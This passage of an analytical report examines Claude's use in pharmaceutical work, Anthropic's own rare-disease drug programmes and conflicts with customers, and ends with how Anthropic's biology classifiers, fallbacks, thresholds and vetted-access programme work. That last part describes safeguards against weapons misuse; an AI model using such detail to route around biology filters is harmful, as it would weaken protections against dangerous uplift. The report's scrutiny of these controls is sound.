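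Narasimhan of Novartis considers choosing targets a largely unsolved problem. But Manifold uses its targets for delivery, so it needs to know that a protein is on lung cells, for example, and doesn't need to show that the protein causes a lung disease. Manifold praised Claude Science for doing the whole job without help, but Anthropic's account contains no results from the experiments. Manifold could learn a good deal by also testing some targets its own scientists had picked and comparing the two groups.

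### Novo Nordisk's clinical study reports

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, uses Claude to produce clinical study reports, which set out a trial's results in up to 300 pages. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports that, by the company's account, producing one took more than ten weeks before Claude and takes ten minutes with it.

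Novo built NovoScribe, a program that uses Claude models to write the reports, and used Claude Code to write much of the software. For each section, the program retrieves relevant material and combines the trial's details with wording that Novo's experts have already approved. This gives the model less opportunity to make things up than if it wrote from scratch.

The ten minutes cover only the drafting. People still review, correct and approve the draft. Waheed Jowiya, a director of digital strategy at Novo, said that writing time had fallen by 90%, which would reduce ten weeks to one. A reduction from ten working weeks to ten minutes would be more than 99.9%. Perhaps the figures differ because the software needs ten minutes but the writers spend several days preparing the material and tidying up the result.

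The starting point also varies. MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, published by the company that supplies NovoScribe's database, gives 12 weeks, and Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants!* (2025) gives about 15. The saving is very large on any of these figures, but they look more like estimates than measured times.

The practical effect is easier to judge from writers' output. Anthropic says that before NovoScribe, each staff writer finished an average of 2.3 reports a year, or about one every 23 weeks. If drafting took 10 to 15 of those weeks and everything else stayed the same, instant drafts would let a writer finish between four and seven reports a year, two to three times as many. The increase could be larger, because Anthropic says review cycles have also halved.

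Anthropic also reports that regulators have responded well to the documents. Their opinion would be the best outside check available, but Anthropic doesn't quote any of them in the case study. It says medicines are "reaching patients faster than ever before" but doesn't name one that arrived sooner.

Anthropic puts the cost of delay at up to $15 million a day in lost sales, so saving ten weeks could be worth about $1 billion for a very successful drug. A company would gain that much only if the study report were the last thing holding up the application. If the company were still waiting for factory data or another trial, a faster report would save only the writers' time.

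According to Wallstreetcn, Novo was spending less on Claude in a year than it paid a single writer. That was excellent value for Novo but a bad sign for Anthropic, because one of its best success stories brought in very little money. The comparison dates from February 2025, and agents that run long analyses use Claude far more than a program that drafts a few reports.

On 16 September 2026 Novo announced a wider agreement with Anthropic. The two companies will first test Claude Science on the research and development work where they expect it to help most. Novo also plans to use Anthropic's models to write more of its software. Jensen reports that Novo disclosed no financial terms. Novo's published results are about documents, so the Claude Science test should give better evidence of whether Claude helps with the research itself.

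Novo has more than one AI supplier. By May it had also chosen OpenAI for work ranging from drug discovery to sales, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic’s Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption to speed R&D*. Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes an agent on Microsoft's cloud that cut the analysis of clinical data from weeks to minutes. Novo's experience is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up this sort of work, but buyers can learn little from it about whether Claude does it better than the alternatives.

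### Enveda's manufacturing records

Enveda, a biotech company that looks for drugs in plants and microbes, had three candidates in human trials by September (Wu, 2026, *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*). Enveda's test of Claude is the most informative of the document results because people and software checked the same pages.

A factory that makes a drug for a trial keeps a record of each batch, including what went in, what the staff did and who signed for it. The developer must check these records for gaps and contradictions. Enveda's manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their working time on documents, according to 龙's summary of Anthropic's October announcement for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

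Enveda and Anthropic built a checker that flags possible problems for people to investigate. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) describes how Enveda tested it:

1. The company took 1,061 pages of records from making a drug for Phase 2.
2. Its own reviewers and outside consultants read the pages and found 11 problems that needed action.
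3. The checker went through read-only copies of the same pages several times.
4. A member of Enveda's quality team judged the findings by asking what an auditor would be likely to raise.

Across several runs, the checker found all 11 problems. In one run, which Enveda timed, it also found seven relevant problems that the human reviewers had missed. That run took just under three hours, including the time people spent judging the flags. This was 89% less time than the almost 26 hours the four reviewers had needed.

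The seven extra problems are the most convincing part, because Enveda raised them with the manufacturer and resolved them, so someone outside the company had to deal with them too. Dan Wee, Enveda's chief execution officer, later called them "seven major findings" at a conference, which is stronger than the evaluation's description of them as relevant.

The time and the perfect score may not belong together, however. It took several runs to find all 11 known problems, but the three hours are for one. Agents often notice different things on different attempts. Suppose the checker had an 80% chance of catching each problem in any one run, and the chances were independent. A single run would then catch all 11 only 9% of the time:

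0.8<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.09

Two runs would catch them all 64% of the time and three runs 92%. Three runs would take nine hours instead of three, which would reduce the saving in reviewers' time from 89% to 65%, but the checker would still be well worth using.

The test also lacked a second human team. A second reader of a long document usually finds mistakes that the first missed, so a second team might have found some of the seven. That team would probably have needed another 26 hours, so the checker looks useful even if it is no better than a second team.

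The checker made some mistakes. For example, it misread a handwritten note, though it flagged the note for a person to verify. A form can also look incomplete when the missing information is recorded elsewhere, so someone has to check. The three hours include that work, so false alarms can't have been overwhelming in this case. Health Data Management points out that this was one comparison on one set of records, and that error rates could differ for other factories and document formats. Enveda has put an example of the checker online, so other companies can try it on their own records.

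Drafting carries different risks from checking. Claude reportedly drafted two important regulatory documents for Enveda, one of them in four hours instead of the usual three months or so. In a draft of an investigator's brochure, which tells trial doctors what is known about a drug and its risks, human reviewers found that the AI had converted a unit wrongly. They corrected it before the document went to the FDA. A wrong flag from the checker wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a wrong unit in a brochure could mislead a doctor about a dose. People therefore have to check every number, which also takes time.

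### Molecules from three partners

After the launch of Claude Science, AInauten's *Anthropic wants to develop its own drugs* criticised Anthropic for having "few concrete proof points" on drug development. The October announcement supplied some. Besides Enveda, three biotech partners reported laboratory results for molecules they had worked on with Claude. 龙 lists these results in detail.

| Partner | Claude's part | Reported result |
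|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Helped six scientists redesign a piece of the genetic instructions in a cancer therapy | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells made about ten times as many receptors |
| Divergence Labs | Generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month, almost without help | Three bound the allergy antibody IgE; 20 stripped it from immune cells, three of them better than the standard drug |
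| BigHat Biosciences | Reanalysed the raw data partway through and helped change the plan | Over ten times tighter binding, 18°C more heat stability and over 100 times slower clumping, not all in the same molecule |

Generate was working on CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add a gene for a receptor that recognises cancer cells, and put the cells back. The treatment works against some blood cancers, and Generate wants to use it on solid tumours. Cells with the new design killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active longer.

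This result has a proper comparison because the laboratory measured the new design against the standard one. It isn't clear, though, what the same six scientists would have produced without Claude. They were already experienced, as Generate designs proteins with AI and has an antibody in Phase 3. The figures are also for one design, and the best result from a batch tends to look slightly worse when a laboratory repeats the test. Solid tumours pose additional problems because the immune cells have to get inside them first.

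Divergence wants to treat food allergies by removing IgE from immune cells completely, whereas existing treatment neutralises free IgE in the blood. The planned drug has two working parts, and the screening found candidates for each. Divergence would still have to combine them in one molecule and show that it is safe.

If the laboratory screened all 35,000 designs, the 23 successes amount to fewer than one in 1,000, compared with more than a quarter of the binders in Anthropic's August experiment. The comparison is unfair to Divergence, because antibodies are generally harder to design than small binders, and pulling IgE off a cell is harder than binding to it. For a company that needs only a few good candidates, the hit rate matters less than the cost of screening the rest. The three designs that beat the standard drug are the ones most worth following up.

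Unlike in the August experiment, Claude saw laboratory results during the work at BigHat. The company's automated laboratory tested about 1,010 variants in about ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the scientists went back to the raw data and changed the measurements they were using and the experiments they had planned.

Changing course like that is ordinary good science, and it's encouraging that Claude could contribute. But it makes Claude's contribution hard to measure, because BigHat was already using AI and robots to improve molecules. A fair test would run the original plan alongside the new one and compare the variants they produced. The gains are also spread across different candidates, while a usable drug has to bind tightly, survive storage and avoid clumping all at once.

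### Choosing targets and forecasting trials

The Column Group, a venture capital firm, is using Claude for an earlier decision, whether a drug target is worth pursuing. It is setting up a company called Pleiades, which plans to run more drug programmes, and more complicated ones, with a small staff. Pleiades has written a skill to assess targets and has applied it to 45 target-disease pairs. It will be years before trials show how good the skill's choices were.

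Bristol Myers Squibb, the last of the six partners to join, uses Claude to analyse plans for early trials and estimate their chance of success. Michael Pourdehnad, who runs the company's early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy, said one prompt produced a full first analysis that would normally take people days.

A quick forecast is useful only if it's accurate, and forecasters have a standard way of checking. They take the difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and average the squares:

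Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Someone who knew nothing about the drugs could score about 0.23 by giving every Phase 2 trial the usual 36% chance of success, so Claude would have to score below that to be worth consulting.

Bristol Myers Squibb has many finished trials to test it on, but Claude may have been trained on reports of the published ones, in which case it would be reproducing a known answer. Trials that ended after Claude's training data cutoff, or that the company never published, would be a fairer test. Pleiades could test its skill for choosing targets in the same way.

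### Use across whole companies

Bristol Myers Squibb had already announced on 20 May that it would give Claude to more than 30,000 employees. Its chief executive, Boerner, told investors in April that the company aimed to use AI to halve the time from choosing a target to finding a lead, a promising molecule that chemists then improve. Fierce Pharma reports this as a goal, with no results yet. This stage is only part of discovery, which takes about four and a half years, so halving it would save less than two and a quarter years.

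The company also hopes to shorten the time between closing a trial's database and applying to regulators, and to use AI when it investigates faults in its factories. These uses are closer to what Novo and Enveda have already tried, so they are more likely to work.

Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* reports that about 60,000 Sanofi employees, in every part of the business including personnel and engineering, use an internal assistant built on Claude every day. People seldom keep using a useless tool every day, so the number is good evidence that Sanofi's staff find the assistant helpful. It is no evidence about drug discovery, because a personnel manager summarising a policy counts the same as a chemist planning an experiment. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, also mentions "significant efficiency gains" but gives no figure.

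Many other companies, including AbbVie, AstraZeneca and Genentech, praise Claude on the same page, mostly for what they hope to do with it. Schrödinger, which makes software for designing molecules, says that on "the projects where it fits best", Claude Code lets it work up to ten times faster in some cases.

### Why the reports tend to flatter

Schrödinger's wording is careful, but even a true statement of this kind can make the overall gain seem larger than it is. If a company has ten equally long projects and Claude makes two of them ten times as fast but does nothing for the other eight, total working time falls by only 18%. The company could still truthfully report a tenfold gain on the projects that suit Claude.

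Anthropic also chooses which customers to write about, so a laboratory that gave up on Claude Science after two weeks is unlikely to appear on a product page. The early testers' complaints about the application's reasoning and Genentech's trouble with bubbles help offset this bias.

Most users compare the new method with their memory of the old one, and other things may have changed in between. At Novo, experts had to approve standard wording for NovoScribe to use, and that wording would probably have saved the writers some time without any AI. Novo could have separated the two effects by giving half its writers only the approved wording and the other half both the wording and NovoScribe.

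These biases probably don't explain all of the reported gains. Even if Francis remembers the old analyses as taking twice as long as they did, Claude is still five times as fast. Reports that mention errors, as Enveda's does, also deserve more trust than those that mention only successes.

The models did less well in outside tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 50% on BixBench3, the test of redoing published analyses. This is consistent with what Francis reported, because his group knew its data, picked the analyses and checked the answers, whereas the agents in the test worked alone. Scientists who skip the checking are unlikely to get the same savings.

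### Where the savings are

The largest time savings are in documents and data analysis, as Kauderer-Abrams predicted in October 2025.

Faster document writing alone could make a drug available about 49 weeks sooner, which is 8% of Narasimhan's twelve years. This rough estimate counts 12 weeks for each of three study reports, one per trial phase, plus the three months that Enveda's regulatory document used to take. It assumes that Claude eliminates all of that time and that every week of it was delaying the next step. The real saving must be lower, because people still review the documents and trial phases often overlap.

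The saving in scientists' time could be much larger. An Enveda chemist who spends 75% of the week on documents has 25% left for chemistry. If Claude cut the paperwork by 89%, as it did in the timed run, the share left for chemistry would rise to about 92%, nearly four times as much. This optimistically assumes that all documents are as easy to speed up as that one set of records. Even so, faster paperwork could lead to more research without a breakthrough in biology.

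The partners' drug discovery work has produced better molecules, though most of it hasn't reached human trials. Bristol Myers Squibb and Anthropic plan to expand their project in 2027 and study whether AI can raise the success rate in early development.

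## Anthropic's own drug programmes and the risk of competing with customers

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed, along with its partners' results, that it owned two drug programmes, both for rare childhood muscle diseases. A year earlier it had sold Claude purely as a tool for other people's research. Drug companies that use Claude on their unpublished work now have to consider whether Anthropic could become a competitor.

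### From tools to drugs

In October 2025 the press described the new life sciences product as a way to help researchers. Tech Brew (2025) wrote that it was meant to take them further along the pipeline after the first phase of drug discovery. Dataconomy quoted Kauderer-Abrams as saying, "We're here to make sure this transformation happens."

Anthropic's announcement left more room for its own drug programmes than these reports suggest. Anthropic wrote that it was "focused on building the tools" for researchers, but also that it wanted Claude to support "the entire process, from early discovery through to translation and commercialization". It did not promise in either statement to leave drug development to its customers. Anthropic doesn't appear to have broken a promise in 2026, though a customer who had bought a tool could fairly feel that Anthropic's role had changed.

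Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio in April 2026 was a step towards developing its own drugs. Coefficient's chief executive, Aris Theologis, had been chief business officer of the biotech company Evozyne, according to Fierce Biotech. That experience is more useful for running drug programmes than for writing software.

At the Claude Science event on 30 June, Anthropic announced preclinical programmes for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic chose to do this because the work fitted its mission and because first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry. Anthropic also said that Claude had analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and flagged 32 candidates for screening on a computer.

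The effort was still at an early stage. On 9 July, the headline of WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) described Anthropic's own studies as plans. The company bought Mithril Medicine that month, and Mithril's two programmes were among Anthropic's first, so it seems to have announced the effort before it had many programmes to run. By September, its biology work had gone beyond computer evaluations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

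### Learning by developing drugs

Kauderer-Abrams's team argues that Anthropic will learn what its tools lack by using them to develop drugs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes the company as saying the best way to find and fix bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". In October Anthropic said the work had already taught it a lot about how Claude needs to improve.

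The argument is plausible because many delays happen away from the computer. Suppose a chemist analyses data with Claude in two hours, then waits three weeks for an outside laboratory to sign a contract. The chemist probably wouldn't report the delay as a software fault, but someone running the whole programme loses those three weeks and has a reason to try having Claude handle the contract.

Anthropic could learn some of this from its six partners without owning any drugs. But a partner may keep its failures private, and Anthropic's contracts with business customers bar it from training models on their material without permission. It can use everything from its own programmes. SynBioBeta describes Anthropic as betting on a combination of general models, laboratory feedback and experience of running a biotech company.

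Yicai's *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购* (Liu, 2026) reports that an employee of XtalPi, a competing Chinese AI drug company, saw the same gap. The employee said that companies like Anthropic lack high-quality experimental data, which is hard to get from public sources. The employee thought it unrealistic for them to build complete laboratories and expected them to work with specialists instead. A few rare disease programmes would supply only a little of the missing data.

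Anthropic can also learn only from the stages of drug development that its own programmes reach. The most advanced one won't enter human trials before late 2028, so Anthropic can't yet learn from it about enrolling patients or running a large trial. It also learns little about the committees and handovers that slow down a company the size of Novo Nordisk, because a tiny team has few of them.

### Mithril Medicine

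Cody Tranbarger founded Mithril in 2025 with the help of Atlas Venture, a life sciences investment firm. According to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), he had arranged financing and mergers for biotech companies at Goldman Sachs, worked for a life sciences investor, and then joined the gene-editing company Prime Medicine. He had also served on the board of Cure Rare Disease, a nonprofit that develops treatments for people whose diseases are too rare to interest drug companies.

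Tranbarger was Mithril's only full-time employee, though he had part-time scientific advisers and Atlas's money. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments. He chose the direction of the research, judged the results and settled how the laboratories would work together. Claude did much of the work in between:

- sorting contracts and drafting emails
- tracking each laboratory's progress
- arranging handovers from one laboratory to the next
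- organising data and helping to plan experiments.

Tranbarger calls this a "Pipeline-in-a-Person".

Mithril worked on two inherited diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy. Healthy muscle cells are firmly attached to the surrounding tissue, which supports them when they contract. In both diseases a genetic fault breaks this attachment, and the muscles become damaged and very weak. In the LAMA2 disease the fault affects laminin, a protein in the surrounding tissue, and in alpha-dystroglycanopathy it affects the molecule on the cell's surface that laminin binds to.

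Mithril's treatment is a bispecific antibody, which can attach to two different targets at once. One part binds to the muscle cell and another to the supporting tissue, linking the two.

Tranbarger went from the idea to early mouse results for the LAMA2 disease in less than 18 months. That is fast compared with the four and a half years that *DrugGym* gives for reaching a preclinical candidate, but an antibody that helps mice may still need changes before safety studies. Geneticists also already knew the cause of the disease, so Tranbarger only had to work out how to repair it. That is easier than the problem Narasimhan considers hardest, finding out whether a target causes the disease at all.

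It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from Claude. Biotech companies with a handful of managers and no laboratory existed long before AI agents, and an experienced founder with two or three colleagues might have been just as quick. Claude clearly helped Tranbarger manage without those colleagues, which saved money. Any time Claude saved was mostly what Narasimhan calls operational delay, because the mice grew and weakened no faster than they would have in any other study.

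### What the mouse data show

In the LAMA2 experiment, mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice and did about twice as well on some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose.

These figures come from research material that Anthropic released. Neither 凤凰网 nor 龙 mentions a journal paper that would let other scientists check how the laboratory chose the mice and whether the people measuring them knew which had received the drug.

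The difference in deaths is too small to rely on. Five mice died across the two groups. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance about 28% of the time, even if the drug did nothing.

The strength results could be more reliable, because every surviving mouse provides a measurement. They may understate the benefit if the weakest untreated mice died before the test. But twice the strength of a very sick mouse could still be far below normal, so a comparison with healthy mice would help. Results for lower doses would also help, because a benefit that grew steadily with the dose would be hard to attribute to chance.

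Anthropic expects human trials to be possible by the end of 2028 if the drug continues to do well. Before then it has to finish preclinical work and manufacture the antibody to the standard required for patients. On that schedule, the drug would go from idea to first patient in about three and a half years, though most of the work is still to come. That would be impressively fast, at roughly half the sum of the *DrugGym* figure and Sertkaya and Berger's estimate for non-clinical work.

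At Sertkaya and Berger's average success rate of 8.5%, the chance that at least one of the two programmes reaches approval is about 16%. The chance may well be different for diseases with a known genetic cause. On their timings, approval would come around 2036, although trials for rare diseases can be shorter. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic, where he still runs both programmes and plans to start several more.

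### The fear of a rival supplier

EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drug companies may come to see Anthropic as a competitive threat because it could develop and sell medicines itself, but adds that it is far too early to draw firm conclusions.

Anthropic couldn't sell a drug for many years, so the more immediate risk to customers is that it could learn from their questions. If a company's scientists spend a month asking Claude about one little-known protein, their questions reveal which drug target they are considering, perhaps before the company has filed a patent. A supplier with its own drug programmes could benefit from knowing this, even if it never saw the molecule. This concern is about incentives, and EMARKETER doesn't report any case in which Anthropic misused a customer's work.

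The ban on training without permission should stop a customer's secret compound from ending up in a future model's answers to a competitor. But an Anthropic employee could still learn something by reading a customer's data, so a drug company would also want limits on which employees can read its requests and for what purpose. Claude Science customers can't stop Anthropic from storing some of their requests.

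The research partnerships bring Anthropic's staff closer to confidential work than ordinary software sales do. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, uses Claude to analyse its unpublished data when it plans trials, according to 龙. Anthropic's life sciences team runs both these partnerships and the company's own drug programmes. A cautious partner could ask Anthropic to use different people for the partnerships and the drug programmes, and to agree in writing not to work on certain diseases.

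Narasimhan's position creates the opposite problem. As a director of Anthropic, he could learn about its drug plans while running Novartis, which might want to work on the same diseases.

### Diseases that customers avoid

Anthropic's best answer to the concern that it will compete with its customers is its choice of diseases. A company that sells diabetes drugs loses nothing if Anthropic treats a rare muscular dystrophy. Few companies would compete for such patients, because it is hard to recover the cost of a drug from so few people. Liu cites a Deloitte study of 20 large drug companies, which put the average cost of developing a drug at $2.67 billion in 2025. At that cost, a drug for a disease with 2,000 patients would have to bring in more than $1.3 million per patient to break even. Even at a tenth of the cost, the figure would be over $130,000.

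Deloitte expected these companies to earn a 7% return on their late-stage drugs, but only 2.9% without the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs. With returns that low, they can afford few projects that are likely to lose money.

But Anthropic's executives told STAT that the company "may" focus on neglected diseases, according to EMARKETER, so it could still choose others. Atlas's investment in Mithril also suggests that at least one investment firm saw a possible profit in these diseases. If Anthropic showed that a bridging antibody worked in children, other companies might take an interest in the disease and compete with Anthropic.

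An agent that learns to coordinate 11 laboratories working on a muscular dystrophy could do the same for other diseases, such as cancer. Anthropic promises its customers this benefit, but the same ability would also make it easier for Anthropic to compete with them if it changed its mind about doing so.

### Who would sell a successful drug

Anthropic bought Mithril for an undisclosed price and now owns its drug programmes. It could license a promising drug to an established drug company before the expensive trials, run the trials and sell the drug itself, or hand the drug to a nonprofit. Licensing would make the established company a partner, while selling the drug itself would make Anthropic a drug company, though one with few products in common with its customers.

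Licensing seems more likely on cost alone, because human trials cost a developer far more than the work before them. It would also fit the argument that Anthropic is developing drugs to learn what Claude lacks, since it can learn this without keeping the profits. But 龙 reports that Anthropic intends to expand the work substantially and keep Claude involved as its drugs enter human trials, which is compatible with either course.

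According to Liu, Anthropic warns in its share registration document that its life sciences business brings risks from laboratory accidents, regulation and failed research, but the company hasn't disclosed how much it earns or spends in that business.

Unlike Anthropic, Alphabet keeps its drug development in a separate company, Isomorphic Labs. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also spun off its drug business, as Anew Labs, which has reportedly raised about $290 million. A separate company makes it easier to keep customers' data away from the people developing drugs. Isomorphic's partnerships show that large drug companies will work with a firm that develops its own drugs if they want its technology enough.

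OpenAI has stayed closer to selling tools. On 20 October it announced that it was buying Orchestra Bio, a software company whose agents track experiments and work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a trial. Tranbarger gave Claude similar work, but buying a software company lets OpenAI more easily present itself to drug companies as a neutral supplier.

### Customers since June

The announcement didn't stop new customers from signing. Novo Nordisk agreed to work with Anthropic 11 weeks later. Its chief executive, Mike Doustdar, said, "Joining forces with Anthropic will supercharge our R&D organization", according to Jensen. Bristol Myers Squibb plans to expand its work with Anthropic.

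Liu also gives more detail on Anthropic's statement that nine of the ten largest drug companies are its customers. As of 30 September 2026, each of the nine had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. That is a small sum for a company with tens of thousands of employees, about the price of 400 standard Team seats for a year. A company that had cut its use of Claude after June could still be counted, because the payments cover a whole year.

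The decisions by Novo and Bristol Myers Squibb are moderately good evidence that drug companies don't yet regard Anthropic as a serious rival. They knew its general plans, and at least one large company went ahead. But Novo signed before Anthropic disclosed that it had bought Mithril, and companies seldom announce that they have stopped using a supplier. Customers may also keep buying Claude but not use it for their most valuable projects, which a list of customers wouldn't show.

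### Scientific software companies

Companies that make the software Claude connects to, such as Benchling, face a different risk. A biologist who asks Claude about an experiment may rarely open Benchling, even though the answer comes from there. If scientists do most of their work in Claude Science, Anthropic will know more about what they need and could build the features they ask for before Benchling does.

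Benchling has some protection because it holds the records and its own agents search them. Companies that mainly sell analysis or project management are more exposed, since Claude can write analysis code and Tranbarger used it to keep track of 11 laboratories. The connectors follow an open standard, so software companies can also offer them to users of other AI models and avoid depending on Anthropic.

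AI drug discovery companies have a similar problem. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* notes that start-ups and secretive drug company departments used to have the field to themselves, and its headline predicts that "commoditisation leads to collaboration". Once every laboratory can run the same design programs through Claude, a start-up can't charge much for access to them. It would have more to offer as a partner that brings its own experimental data, which Anthropic lacks.

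Some drug companies are already building Claude into their laboratories. In an endorsement published by Anthropic, Aviv Regev, Genentech's head of research, said the company was using Anthropic's models to build infrastructure for "autonomous, closed-loop discovery", in which AI would plan experiments and learn from the results. A company would find it harder to change suppliers if its laboratory were organised around one model than if it used Claude to search its notebooks.

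## Safety limits on biology and who gets the strongest models

When Anthropic offered scientists free subscriptions in August 2026, ten months after it began selling Claude to biologists, it limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models for their research. The more capable Fable models, which included its best generally available model, would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic cited "potential dual-use risks", meaning that the same help could also serve someone making weapons.

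### Why Anthropic worries about biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how medical and dangerous work overlap. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about such work may not contain enough information for a filter to determine who is asking or why.

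Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't get anywhere else. The company cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states already employ specialists, though, so an AI model would probably make more difference to a small group that has none.

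Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger safeguards at higher tiers of risk. The company adopted its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs, which writes about AI in the drug industry. Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had experts try to obtain dangerous help from it, ran automated tests, and held an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next tier, so it kept the same safeguards.

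Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and it has changed one. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same risk report, Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold.

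### How the filters work

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's responses for restricted biology. When a classifier detects any, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including programmers, so a biologist would have triggered them much more often.

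Over the next two months, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. The new version, released on 7 August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their symptoms and laboratory results, students could ask about biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a careful bet".

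Drug developers gained much less, because Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Most drug programmes involve at least the last two.

Even a good filter will block many harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are really dangerous is then

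*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one request in a million is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. These numbers are invented for illustration. A company that fears even one successful attack has to accept many false alarms unless it can find out who is asking.

### What a laboratory gets for its money

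By November 2026, a laboratory's access to Claude for biology depended on the class of model:

| Class | Who can use it | Biology research |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | All customers | Allowed, with some filters |
| Fable | All customers | Passed to an Opus model |
| Mythos | Vetted organisations | Allowed, with filters meant for professional research |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Because of Fable's safeguards, a laboratory that pays for Fable and asks it to redesign an antibody will get an answer from Opus, even though the model behind Fable could give a better one.

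Opus is still useful. Opus 4.8 designed the binders for TNF-alpha, and Opus 5 read the chemist's raw data. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The restriction may therefore have made little difference to biologists in August.

The gap opened in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test. Opus 5.5 later scored 58.7%, but Fable 5.2 then reached 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By November, biologists without special access were again roughly one generation of models behind. The scores are for scientific work in general, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

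The restriction also limits how far customers can expect to match Anthropic's own results. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bound their targets nearly half the time, but most laboratories couldn't use the model. Anthropic did publish the code for the faster biology software that Mythos 5.1 and an unreleased model wrote, so laboratories could use that.

On a later 24-hour test of binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. This suggests that a model in the ordinary class had caught up with the Mythos models. However, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and the product page has no score for the version customers use. For protein design, the safeguards may now limit a laboratory more than the class of model does.

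Fallbacks can also make research harder to repeat. If a laboratory asks Fable to assess 200 compounds and the filter sends 30 of them to Opus, some of the differences between their assessments could come from the change of model. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. These records have mattered more since October, when Claude Science became able to retry a flagged biology message on another model.

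### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme lets some biologists use Mythos for professional research and development with looser biology safeguards, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Members also get Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters.

Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August. In early September the programme was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. That excluded foreign drug companies such as Novo Nordisk, unless an American subsidiary could qualify. By 9 November Anthropic had expanded the programme, and organisations doing "beneficial" biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

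Anthropic has published little about how it chooses members. It describes them as life sciences professionals and vetted organisations, but neither the September announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 product page lists what applicants have to prove or gives the number of members. The product page describes the organisations using Mythos 5.1, including those in cybersecurity, as "a small set".

Anthropic also keeps members' Mythos requests for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It is introducing a system that would store them on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can have Anthropic keep nothing, but the product page lists no such exception for biologists. A drug company may therefore have to choose between using the best model and keeping an unpublished molecule off Anthropic's computers.

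Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so price is less of an obstacle. However, university researchers can't get Mythos through Anthropic's grants. Anthropic screens applicants for research that could enable harm, but it tells them in its guidance that the grants don't cover models that aren't public.

The American government can also interrupt access. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that made Mythos 5 unavailable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the government approved restoring access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, 17 days after the model's launch. A laboratory that built a long drug programme around Mythos would have to plan for the possibility of another interruption.

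### Whether the limits are too strict

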